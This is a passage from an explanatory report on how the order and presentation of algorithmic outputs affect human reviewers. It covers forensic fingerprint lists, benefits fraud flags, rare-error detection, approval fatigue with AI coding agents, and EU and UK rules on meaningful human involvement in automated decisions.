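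*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reported more encouraging results. People marked brief arousals in sleep recordings, with AI either from the start or as a later quality check. One measure of improvement in arousal counts was about four times as high with the later check, which also reduced undercounting by about 24 percentage points. But timing made no significant overall difference to whether people marked the right individual events. A scorer can reach the right total by missing one event and marking another that isn't there, so the better counts don't prove that every mark improved.

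### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic laboratories faced this problem before they used AI. An examiner who looks at a suspect's fingerprint and then at a blurred mark from a crime scene may start to see the suspect's ridges in the mark. Investigators found this kind of backwards reasoning in the FBI's mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield. The FBI later required its examiners to document their analysis of a mark before looking at a suspect's print.

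Dror and colleagues set out a general procedure in 2015 called linear sequential unmasking. It works in this order:

1. The examiner studies the trace from the crime scene on its own.
2. She records what she sees, what she concludes from it and how confident she is.
3. Only then does she receive the reference material, such as the suspect's print, and compare the two.
4. She receives any other context she needs as late as the work allows.
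5. If she changes an earlier observation, she logs the change, her reason and what she had seen by then.

The forensic examiner never receives facts irrelevant to her task, such as a confession. An expanded version of this procedure from 2021 covers other forensic decisions and orders information by its relevance, objectivity and power to bias.

The examiner records both her first conclusion and the details that support it, which makes it harder for her to reinterpret a smudge later without anyone noticing. The log also means she doesn't have to rely on memory, which can be wrong, as when the pilots studied by Mosier, Skitka and Heers "remembered" cues that had never been there. She can still change her mind, and sometimes should, because the suspect's print may draw her attention to a real feature she missed.

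A benefits office could adapt the procedure by having the officer read the tenancy agreement, bank statements and letters first. She would record that two people share the account, that a letter says they are sisters, and that she would continue the payment. She would then see the algorithm's reasons, including the shared account she had already dealt with, followed by the score of 87 and finally the colleague's remark about the rent. If she then decided to suspend the payment, a supervisor could see whether she did so because of a new fact or only because of the score.

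The parallel isn't exact, because an examiner can't identify a mark without a print to compare it with, whereas the officer may be able to decide the whole claim without the score. She may also know that the algorithm flagged every claim in her queue, and so know part of its verdict before she opens the first document. Mixing in unflagged claims, as DWP does, would make her less certain that any given claim was flagged.

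Evidence that the procedure reduces errors in real casework is also hard to get, because laboratories seldom know for certain who left a mark. The case for it rests mainly on experiments such as Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues', in which examiners judged the same marks differently depending on whether they saw them alone or beside a print. Those experiments show that the order of work can affect conclusions, but they don't measure how many mistaken identifications a laboratory would avoid by changing it.

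### Extra time

Asking reviewers to judge before they see the verdict takes longer mainly when seeing it first would have let them skip the evidence. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study had to examine the X-rays either way, and recording a provisional answer didn't lengthen the task. The puzzle-solvers could save time by taking the AI's suggestion, and under time pressure those who answered before seeing it took about a third longer.

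If the office already expects its officer to read the documents, committing first adds only the time she takes to record a provisional decision. That might be 15 seconds per claim, or less than nine minutes for 34 claims. If she has been approving claims without reading them, the new screen will slow her much more, but only because she will be doing the review the office thought she was already doing.

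The objection is stronger in an emergency, where people may also act before late advice arrives. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made time-critical medical decisions against a countdown, and the AI's recommendation appeared later than the other information. Participants answered and moved on before 103 of the 306 correct recommendations and 31 of the 102 incorrect ones appeared. A commit-first screen should therefore keep the case open until the reviewer has seen the verdict, unless waiting could cause harm.

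### Attachment to the first answer

People may defend an answer just because they gave it. This is consistent with the radiologists agreeing less with the AI, even when it was right. Swaroop and colleagues also suggest that experts may pay less attention to advice after putting effort into their own decision.

Whether this does more harm than good depends on how accurate the reviewer and the algorithm are. In the benefits example, out of 1,000 claims there are 80 on which only the algorithm is right and 60 on which only the officer is right at first. Suppose that with the verdict first, she accepts the algorithm's answer on 75% of the 80 and keeps her own on 50% of the 60. A commit-first screen changes these rates to 65% and 70%:

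more of her own right answers kept: 60 × 20% = 12 errors avoided

less of the algorithm's good advice accepted: 80 × 10% = 8 errors added

The office makes four fewer errors. But if the algorithm were better, and the officer alone was right on 20 claims instead of 60, the same changes would avoid 4 errors and add 8. Under-reliance is therefore a serious objection when the algorithm is much more accurate than its reviewers and they rarely have information that it lacks, but a weaker one when they have evidence that wasn't in its input, such as the sisters' letter.

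When the officer and the algorithm disagree, an office can also send the case to a second person, as Amoei and colleagues propose, so that the officer doesn't have to choose between defending her answer and giving it up. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for a related arrangement, in which the human and the AI assess each case separately and their results are then combined. It objects to the usual practice of showing people the AI's answer first because they then have to work out whether that answer is right, and may not be able to.

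### Dislike and evasion

Users often prefer to see the algorithm's output before making their own judgment, although this protects them less against error. In the study of sleep recordings, most scorers wanted the AI from the start because they thought it would make them more efficient and confident, and experienced scorers were particularly likely to say so. However, accuracy tended to be higher when the AI came later.

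Reviewers' dislike of a design that works is a weak reason to reject it, but it becomes a strong one if they respond by avoiding the work. An officer who wants to see the score can enter "continue payment" on every claim and change the answer a second later, leaving the office with a record of independent judgements that nobody made. The office could detect some of this by looking for first answers that never vary, or that arrive before anyone could have read the documents.

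Requiring a first judgement on only a sample of claims would be less tiresome and would still show how officers judge without the verdict, but it could make them less careful on the claims where the verdict still comes first. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people without time pressure relied more on bad advice when the advice-first format was mixed with others than when they saw it on every puzzle. The researchers call this a scarcity effect. They didn't find it under time pressure, but an office that tries sampling should check for it.

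If the screen shows the verdict only on request, the officer doesn't have to see it, but she has to know when she needs help. Suppose she feels unsure about 30 of the 80 claims on which only the algorithm is right, and asks for the verdict only on those. She can correct at most 30 of her errors. The other 50 remain because she was confident and didn't ask. Slovic's study of horse-race handicappers shows that confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy.

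### Losing the algorithm's help with the search

An algorithm can be useful because it can direct reviewers to important evidence. If an officer judges a hundred-page file without that help, she may miss that the same bank account appears on another claim, and her first judgement will then be independent but badly informed. This objection to judging first is strongest when the evidence is long and the important part is small. It hardly applies to a pair of passport photographs, where the reviewer can see everything at once.

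The office could show the officer where to look before showing her the algorithm's conclusion. The screen might display "account also appears on claim B" and link to both claims and the letter, without a score or the word "fraud". In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, raters did better with selected quotations than without help, at least before they had much practice. But if the screen points only to suspicious items, the officer will guess the verdict, so it should also point to documents that might explain those items.

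Alternatively, she could search alone first and then see what the algorithm had found. Participants in the sleep-recording study were also searching, for brief events in a long recording, and their counts improved more when the AI was used as a later check. A reviewer who has already searched can use the algorithm's list to find what she missed. If she starts from the list, she may stop looking at the end of it.

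## How does the order of a list or a queue change judgement?

Reviewers seldom see just one item. A fingerprint examiner gets a candidate list of possible matches that a search algorithm returned, usually with the most similar at the top. At most one of them can be right. A benefits officer works through a queue of claims and has to decide each one separately. In both cases, what a reviewer has just looked at can change how carefully she looks at the next item.

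### Moving the true match in a fingerprint list

*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) tested whether a candidate's rank affects working examiners. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) is the kind of software that produces these candidate lists. All 23 examiners were qualified to testify in court. They didn't know about the study, because the researchers sent them the test lists as part of their normal casework.

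The researchers used 160 marks of medium or low quality, half with lists of 10 candidates and half with lists of 20. They made five versions of each list. One left out the true match, and the others had it first, near the top, low down or last. Examiners received different versions for the same mark. They had to compare every candidate and record an identification, exclusion or inconclusive result, even if they had already found a match. In total, they made 55,200 comparisons (160 marks × an average of 15 candidates × 23 examiners).

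The true match appeared 1,832 times. Examiners missed it 502 times, or 27.4%, counting both wrong exclusions and inconclusive results. Its position made no significant difference overall:

| Position of the true match | Share missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Low | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

Examiners spent significantly more time on the true match when it came first in the list than when it came anywhere lower. The difficulty of the prints can't explain this, since the same pair appeared in different positions for different examiners.

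Examiners missed matches more often in quick comparisons, and the match's position in the list made the most difference in those comparisons. If the study's statistical model uses natural logarithms, a comparison half as long had about 50% higher odds of ending in a miss when the match was below first place, but only about 24% higher odds when it was first. Dror and Wertheim conclude that examiners hurry over lower candidates and miss matches as a result. But the researchers didn't control how long examiners spent, and an examiner may finish quickly because she has already wrongly decided that two prints differ.

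Two further experiments with new prints gave mixed results. In the first, examiners missed more matches in shuffled lists than in lists that kept the algorithm's order. Shuffling also roughly halved the average score shown beside the true match, so the examiners may have been responding to the score rather than the order. The second experiment varied the order, the scores and the match's position together. Neither order nor position had a significant overall effect on misses, and position no longer affected comparison time. Spreading the scores further apart had no significant overall effect on misses in either experiment, though examiners in the second spent longer on candidates with higher scores.

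### Rank or resemblance?

Examiners in the first experiment also made 49 false identifications, or 0.09% of all comparisons. In 37 of these, the examiner had reported more than one match in the same list, which the examiners knew was impossible. Dror and Wertheim treat these 37 as possible clerical errors, such as a double click, and excluding them leaves 12. The false identifications clustered in the first two places whether or not the 37 are included. Counting all 49, the odds of a false identification fell by about 35% with each step down a list of 10 and about 42% with each step down a list of 20.

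Rank may not have caused the false identifications to cluster near the top of the list. The search algorithm puts the prints most similar to the mark first, so a non-match near the top will usually look more like the mark than one near the bottom. An examiner who ignored rank could still make most of her false identifications near the top.

Dror and Wertheim reply that some of these errors occurred in lists that also contained the true match. If resemblance were responsible, they argue, false identifications would appear only in lists without the true match. But a true match in fifteenth place doesn't make the first candidate look less like the mark, and an examiner working down the list sees the first candidate sooner. She may also fail to recognise the true match when she reaches it, as happened more than a quarter of the time. The supporting evidence is also thin, since only four such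 errors occurred in the lists of 20, and all four may have been clerical errors.

Shuffling the non-matches would separate the effect of rank from that of resemblance. The second experiment shuffled them in some lists, and its 31 false identifications again tended to fall near the top. However, the analysis estimated a single effect of position for shuffled and unshuffled lists together, so it can't show whether false identifications still clustered near the top in the shuffled lists.

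*Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* points out that larger databases are also more likely to return deceptively similar prints from the wrong person. Dror and Wertheim searched the prints of just over 3,000 people. Suppose that one person in 10 million has a print that could fool an examiner comparing it with a particular mark. A search of 3,000 people would include such a person about once in 3,300 searches, while a search of 47 million would include four or five on average. The low rate of false identifications in Dror and Wertheim's study is therefore a poor guide to searches of a national database.

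### The Brandon Mayfield case

After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the FBI searched a database holding the fingerprints of over 47 million people for the source of a mark found on a bag of detonators. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, the search of criminal records returned 20 candidates, and an examiner decided that the fourth was a match. Following the laboratory's usual practice, he didn't compare the rest. A second examiner verified the match. Two colleagues who looked at the prints informally noticed differences but didn't complete an examination.

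The fourth candidate was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, whom the FBI arrested that May. About two weeks later, Spanish police told the FBI that the mark came from another man. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI apologised to him and his family, according to the same office's *A Review of the FBI’s Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011).

The case is sometimes useful as a warning about candidate lists, but it better illustrates how a huge database can supply a look-alike. It isn't an example of someone picking the top candidate. It also shows a weakness of stopping early, because an examiner who stops at the first convincing candidate can't know whether a later one is more convincing. The order of the list may therefore determine which person she identifies. Dror and Wertheim's examiners had to finish every list, so their results don't measure this effect.

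### Lists of faces

Police also use software that compares a face from a camera with a database and returns a list of similar faces. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 members of the public saw a picture of a robber and pictures of three candidates. Each candidate had a randomly assigned "biometric confidence score", and none was the robber.

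| Score shown | Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 | Share of the 110 identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

People rated a face as looking more like the robber if it had a higher score, but they were no more likely to identify it. The face with a score of 98 always came first and the one with 84 always came last, so either the score or the position could have raised the ratings.

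About 74% of participants identified one of the three innocent men. For these participants, being given a list at all may have been a greater risk than its order. In a second task, random biographical details replaced the scores. Whichever man was said to have convictions for similar crimes received 51.2% of the identifications, compared with 26.2% for a man said to have been in prison at the time and 22.6% for a man said to have served in the Coast Guard.

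The participants had no special training, and 128 of the 149 made at least two mistakes on a six-item attention check. But professionals also find such lists difficult. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues gave passport officers lists of eight candidates. The officers were wrong about half the time and did no better than students, though specialist facial examiners did considerably better than both.

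### Shuffling, hidden scores and shorter lists

Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, report the Dutch national police's concern that if an accurate algorithm puts 95% of the matches it finds in first place, examiners may pay little attention to the other candidates or skip them. The force was considering whether to remove the scores and shuffle the list, but Gibb and Riemen say this needs more research.

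How much time shuffling adds depends on when examiners stop. Suppose the match is first in 95% of the ranked lists that contain it, and is otherwise equally likely to be anywhere from second to twentieth. An examiner who stops when she finds it will make an average of 1.5 comparisons with a ranked list and 10.5 with a shuffled one. At two minutes per comparison, the ranked list will take her an average of 3 minutes and the shuffled one 21.

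However, most searches find no match, and the examiner then has to compare all 20 candidates whatever their order. If one list in five contains a match, shuffling the ranked lists raises the average number of comparisons from 16.3 to 18.1, an increase of only 11%. In a laboratory that requires examiners to finish every list, shuffling adds no comparisons.

Shuffling can do more harm when examiners don't have time to study every candidate closely. With the same assumptions, if the list contains the match, the first five candidates will include it 96% of the time in a ranked list and 25% of the time in a shuffled one. Rank is useful information, and an examiner with little time should use it. Nobody has established whether random order would prevent more errors than it caused, so Dror and Wertheim don't recommend it.

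Hiding the scores doesn't lengthen the search. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that reviewers could see them after recording a decision, as in the commit-first designs described earlier. But scores had little effect in the fingerprint experiments and didn't change which face people chose, so hiding them probably won't prevent many errors.

A shorter list saves more time but can leave out the match. In the example above, cutting the list from 20 candidates to 10 would lose about 2.6% of the matches. If examiners missed 27.4% of the matches in the longer list, they would have to miss no more than about 25.4% of those in the shorter list to make up for that loss. Stewart and Kukucka cite research in which longer lists of faces made people less accurate. Dror and Wertheim found no effect of list length on misses, although their examiners spent longer on the true match in the shorter lists.

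An office could show a few candidates first and let reviewers open the rest. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues tested this in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) with 54 online workers who sorted customers' messages into 21 categories. Some saw all the categories in alphabetical order. Others saw an algorithm's five most likely categories, ranked and marked with probabilities, and could click "View More" for the other 16. People with the short list were 6% more accurate and faster, especially when the list included the right category.

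The stronger of the two algorithms in that experiment had the right category in its top five for 94% of messages, and the weaker one for 86%. Without the "View More" button, people using the weaker algorithm could not have answered 14% of the messages correctly. The experiment changed the length, order and markings of the list together, so the shorter list may not be the only cause of the improvement.

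The Dutch police already guard against missed matches in another way. If an examiner finds no match, she adjusts the features that the algorithm searches for and runs the search again. If she still finds none, a third examiner repeats the process. This takes more work than shuffling, but it can also find a match that the algorithm left off the first list.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

The share of cases in a queue that contain an error can affect how well reviewers find the errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by asking people to look for tools among other overlapping objects, a task similar to checking X-rays of luggage.

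| Share of displays with a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People miss a larger share of tools when tools are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When people seldom find anything, they give up each search sooner. They also raise their response criterion, so an ambiguous shape has to look more like a tool before they report it. Raising the criterion can be rational if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, because demanding more evidence when tools are rare reduces the total number of mistakes. Someone with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who minimized mistakes this way would miss 16% of tools that appear half the time and 54% of tools that appear a tenth of the time. But in luggage screening, a miss is much worse than a false alarm, so this policy would be bad.

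People may also fall into a rhythm of answering "no". In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses for rare targets disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that this didn't solve the problem in harder searches. An undo button could therefore help an officer who clicks too fast, but not one who never opened the letter.

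The effect also occurs outside the laboratory, among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms with known answers to the ordinary work of breast-screening radiologists, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added mammograms. When radiologists read the same images in a test where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. They knew the second reading was a test with no patients waiting, which may explain part of the difference.

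Prevalence may also have affected the fingerprint study. About half of Dror and Wertheim's lists contained the true match, but examiners find no match in most real searches. If the low-prevalence effect applies to fingerprint examiners, they could miss more than 27.4% of similar matches in their ordinary work.

For someone who reviews an algorithm's outputs, the rare target is a wrong output. As the algorithm improves, its errors become rarer, and the reviewer may miss a larger share of them. If the percentages from the tool experiment applied to 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would catch 84 errors out of 100, but only 7 out of 10. The better algorithm would still leave fewer errors after review (3 instead of 16), but the reviewer would have to read all 1,000 outputs to correct 7.

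### How one decision affects the next

Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue studied successive decisions by US asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016). The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely, as when someone expects tails after several heads.

Asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. The effect was stronger after two decisions in the same direction, and weaker among experienced judges. It is hard to prove from these records alone that a judge's standards changed, because nobody knows which applicants deserved asylum. Baseball umpires provide a better check because cameras record where each pitch went. Umpires were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous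 call had been a strike, even after controlling for the pitch's location. Loan officers in an experiment showed the same pattern most clearly when their pay didn't depend on making good decisions.

In a queue of 1,000 claims, a shift of three percentage points could change about 30 decisions. That is small compared with the other effects in this section, but it is arbitrary, because a claimant's ability to pay her rent may depend on which file the reviewer read before hers.

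Earlier cases can also pull a decision towards them. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists* (2021), Manassi and colleagues found that radiologists judged a simulated lesion to be more like the one they had just seen than it really was. Perhaps people see similar images as more alike but try to avoid long runs of the same verdict. An office can't assume that the two effects will cancel out. If it assigns claims in random order, it can check its own records for both effects.

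### First impressions of an algorithm

Reviewers also learn how far to trust the algorithm as they work through the queue. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely than others to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better. Seeing mistakes seemed to reduce their confidence in the algorithm more than in a person.

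Nourani and colleagues varied the order of tasks in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021). Participants checked whether people in cooking videos had followed kitchen rules, using an AI that recognised the activities in the videos. Some started with rules that the AI handled well, and others with rules that it handled badly. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors because they did more of the checking themselves, but they underestimated what the AI could do.

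Chance alone can give two officers different first impressions of the same algorithm. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, 35% of officers will see no errors in their first ten cases, while 26% will see at least two. An officer who sees several errors early may then ignore the advice and pay little attention when it proves right. These experiments were short and mostly involved people new to the systems, so the impressions might fade over months of work. They are less likely to fade if the officer seldom learns which verdicts were correct.

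An office could give every new reviewer the same set of practice cases, with known answers, that shows where the algorithm typically succeeds and fails. Participants in a study by von Felten and colleagues came to distrust a tool that kept diagnosing dengue, but they learned about its weakness only by working through the cases.

### Parole decisions and meal breaks

A case's place in the day may affect how it is decided. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. Judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The share fell almost to zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. The paper suggests that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he was.

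That explanation holds only if the cases at the end of a session are similar to those at the start. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that they weren't, because the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each group. Prisoners without a lawyer succeeded in 15% of cases, compared with 35% for those with one. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they adjusted for legal representation, but this can't correct for every difference between the cases.

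Glöckner offered another explanation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for refusals. If judges put off long cases that would otherwise start just before lunch, the last rulings before a break will include more refusals even if hunger and tiredness have no effect. Glöckner's simulations showed that this kind of planning could produce a sizeable part of the decline in favourable rulings.

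The size of the effect is a reason for doubt. The psychologist Daniel Lakens has argued that if hunger changed decisions this much, people would have noticed long ago and organised their lives around it. *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (2023), which covered roughly half a million cases, found more acquittals when Muslim judges were fasting. Religious fasting differs from waiting for lunch, but the result makes it harder to conclude from the parole study that hunger generally makes judges harsher.

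The study only weakly supports scheduling breaks to prevent harsh decisions. It is still worth testing whether tired people choose the easier option in a benefits office, where that option could be to suspend a payment.

### Approving one output after another

When an algorithm produces outputs faster than people can read them, the number of reviews can itself become a problem. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months, using a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process.

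Software development now has a similar problem. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, reported in 2025 that developers on teams with high AI use merged 98% more code changes, while review times rose by 91%. The teams compared may differ in other ways, and the figures don't measure whether reviewers caught fewer faults.

AI agents that take actions such as editing files and running commands may ask a person to approve each one, which is another kind of review. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. That figure is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests, but it could also mean that most requests are harmless. If 10 of 1,000 requested actions were dangerous, a careful person who refused only those would approve 99% of requests, while a person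 who refused 7% at random would stop, on average, fewer than one of the ten.

People also stop approving each action individually. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looked wrong. The data can't show whether this catches more harmful actions, and people who choose to use an agent hundreds of times may differ from those who don't.

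One response is to ask people for permission less often. Anthropic said in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that restricting which files and network connections an AI agent could reach reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use. The company didn't report whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

Research on medical alerts suggests that repetition may matter more than workload. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examined reminders in an electronic record system. Clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as they received more of them for the same patient, particularly if many were repeats. The study found no separate effect of overall workload, and no general decline in acceptance over time after a new alert was introduced. Clinicians who grew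 tired of the reminders ignored the computer, whereas an officer who accepts every fraud verdict follows it, but both choose the option that lets them move on.

Long runs of cases don't always make experts less accurate. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2024) analysed readings of more than a million women's mammograms by 360 experts. The experts became faster and raised fewer false alarms as they worked through a batch, with no significant change in the share of cancers they found. They were highly trained and examined the images themselves, rather than approving an algorithm's conclusions. But the study is much larger than most laboratory experiments on fatigue, and it gives a reason to test whether performance declines before assuming that it does.

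### Changing the queue

An office can make errors more common in the list by adding seeded cases, which are outputs it knows are wrong. It can also use them to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Raising the error rate from 1% to 10% would take 100 more wrong outputs. If reviewers then missed 16% of errors instead of 30%, as in the tool experiment, they would miss 1.6 of the 10 real errors instead of 3. The office would need 100 extra reviews to catch about 1.4 more real errors, and reviewers would probably reject more correct outputs too.

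Short bursts of practice may take less time. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues occasionally gave people a short block in which targets were common and told them whether each answer was right. People then missed fewer rare targets in the ordinary blocks that followed, which gave no feedback. An officer could begin a shift with ten practice claims, half of them wrongly flagged. At two minutes each, these would take 20 minutes. The office would need to check how long the benefit lasted.

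The evidence that breaks improve decisions is weaker. The parole study can't establish that they do, and the mammogram readers didn't find fewer cancers as a batch went on. Reviewers need breaks for their own well-being, and an office can test whether breaks also affect accuracy by randomly varying their timing.

Giving a second reviewer the same cases in a different order could prevent both reviewers from being tired or distracted on the same case. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested this in a trial with over a million women, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (2016). In half the batches, the second reviewer read the mammograms in the opposite order to the first. Cancer detection was no better than when both used the same order.

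Random order prevents the same kind of claimant from always coming last, as unrepresented prisoners did in the parole hearings. It also makes the office's records more informative, because harder cases arriving later can't then explain a decline towards the end of the day. Even in random order, one decision can influence the next.

Sorting by risk has a clearer practical advantage, because officers who can't finish the queue will at least have looked at the most suspicious claims. But the order reveals part of the algorithm's verdict, even if the screen hides the score. It also affects how accurate officers expect the flags to be. In the earlier example of 116 flagged claims, 60% of the first 20 flags are right, so an officer who starts at the top may expect much the same from the rest, of which only about 6% are right.

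The office could instead divide the queue into high-risk and lower-risk groups and shuffle the claims within each. When an officer moves from one group to the other, the office could display the share of past flags that were right. If officers usually finish the whole queue, sorting by risk saves nothing, and the office can put the claims in random order or start with the tenants whose rent is due soonest.

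## What do regulators ask of a review screen, and does the evidence back them?

An office that redesigns its screen or reorders its queue must also comply with the law. European and British law contain almost nothing about screens. The legal question is whether a person takes a real part in the decision, and data protection regulators have tried to work out what that means for the information a reviewer sees.

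### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as a tenant losing their housing allowance. According to *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, an organisation may make these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits them or the person has explicitly consented.

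Article 22's restriction no longer applies if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, so an organisation might try to escape it by adding a reviewer who approves everything. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that EU guidelines rule this out. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and human oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". A benefits office could therefore break the law even if an officer clicks a button on every claim.

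Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

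The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Articles 22A to 22D replaced it on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox describes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The old rule banned most solely automated decisions with significant effects, while the new ones generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", so British organisations still need to know what counts as meaningful.

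### Advice on information, layout and order

The Dutch data protection authority published the final version of its guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises it as requiring interfaces that prevent automation bias and put data in context, manageable workloads, and real authority to override. "Requiring" may be too strong, because the authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), describes the document as practical help. Several people who commented on the draft also found its legal status unclear, according to *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of the responses.

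The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published two documents on human oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines common assumptions about such oversight and is not intended as a legal interpretation. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turns that analysis into a self-assessment for EU institutions, but it is not a formal test of compliance.

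The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has drafted guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on the new articles. It took comments from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the guidance was still a draft in June. One part, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), deals with people who challenge a solely automated decision and ask for a human to review it.

The advice in these documents overlaps, but only some of it concerns the order of information:

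| | Information | Interface | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consultation draft | Enough to decide, but not so much that it overwhelms; context for abstract scores | Neutral colours, explanations of figures, a way to correct or add data | Consider what reviewers see first; sometimes have them decide without the algorithm |
| EDPS, 2025 analysis | Confidence scores and reasons, without excess detail | Clear and simple; no colours that encourage hasty acceptance | Auditors should assess whether reviewers should judge before they see the output |
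| EDPS, checklist | Confidence scores and plain-language reasons; sensitive data hidden unless needed | Override buttons within easy reach; tests with typical users | No item on order, but periodic tests without the system |
| ICO, draft on challenged decisions | All relevant data and original facts the system used, plus evidence from the person affected | No specific advice | No specific advice |

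The Dutch draft comes closest to the concerns of the benefits office. It warns that a red risk score may imply fraud where there is none, and that a label such as "potential fraudster" can anchor what the reviewer does next. It also warns that a score of 0.5 means little to someone who doesn't know what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. The authority thinks even alphabetical order can matter, because sorting people by town might lead to more investigations in Amsterdam than in Zoetermeer.

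To stop reviewers from falling into a routine, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding control questions, mixing in randomly chosen cases that the algorithm didn't flag, and varying how the screen presents its output. The authority acknowledges that a different presentation may change the decision. Two tenants with identical claims could then get different answers because their officers saw different screens. An office could avoid this by varying the display only on the cases it mixes in, but its officers might then recognise them.

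When someone in the UK challenges an algorithm's decision, the order of information is harder to control. The reviewer usually knows the outcome because the person is complaining about it. To let her judge the case before learning the outcome, an office would have to remove it from the file and perhaps mix challenged cases with unchallenged ones. A reviewer could start from the algorithm's answer and still meet the ICO's conditions, which are only that she considers both the original data and the new evidence and has the authority to change the result.

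### What the UK regulator found in recruitment

In 2026, ICO also reported on how employers use automated recruitment tools. These tools typically score candidates from written applications or skills tests, and a hiring manager views the scores on a dashboard and chooses who goes through to the next stage. Most employers regarded the tools as support for a human decision, but ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, employers were using them to make solely automated decisions.

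The problem mainly affected candidates with low scores. In one case study, a dashboard rated each candidate red, amber or green and let the manager open the person's answers. She had been trained to review every candidate, but she concentrated on the green ones, looked at some of the amber ones, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one and could have read the answers.

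The same screen can therefore lead to meaningful involvement in the decision about one applicant and none in the decision about another. Suppose 200 people apply and the tool rates 100 of them red, including ten who would have been good at the job. A manager who reads only the green and amber applications can reject unsuitable people whom the tool overrated, but she will never find those ten. Reading the red applications for five minutes each would take her more than eight hours, and the employer bought the tool to avoid that work.

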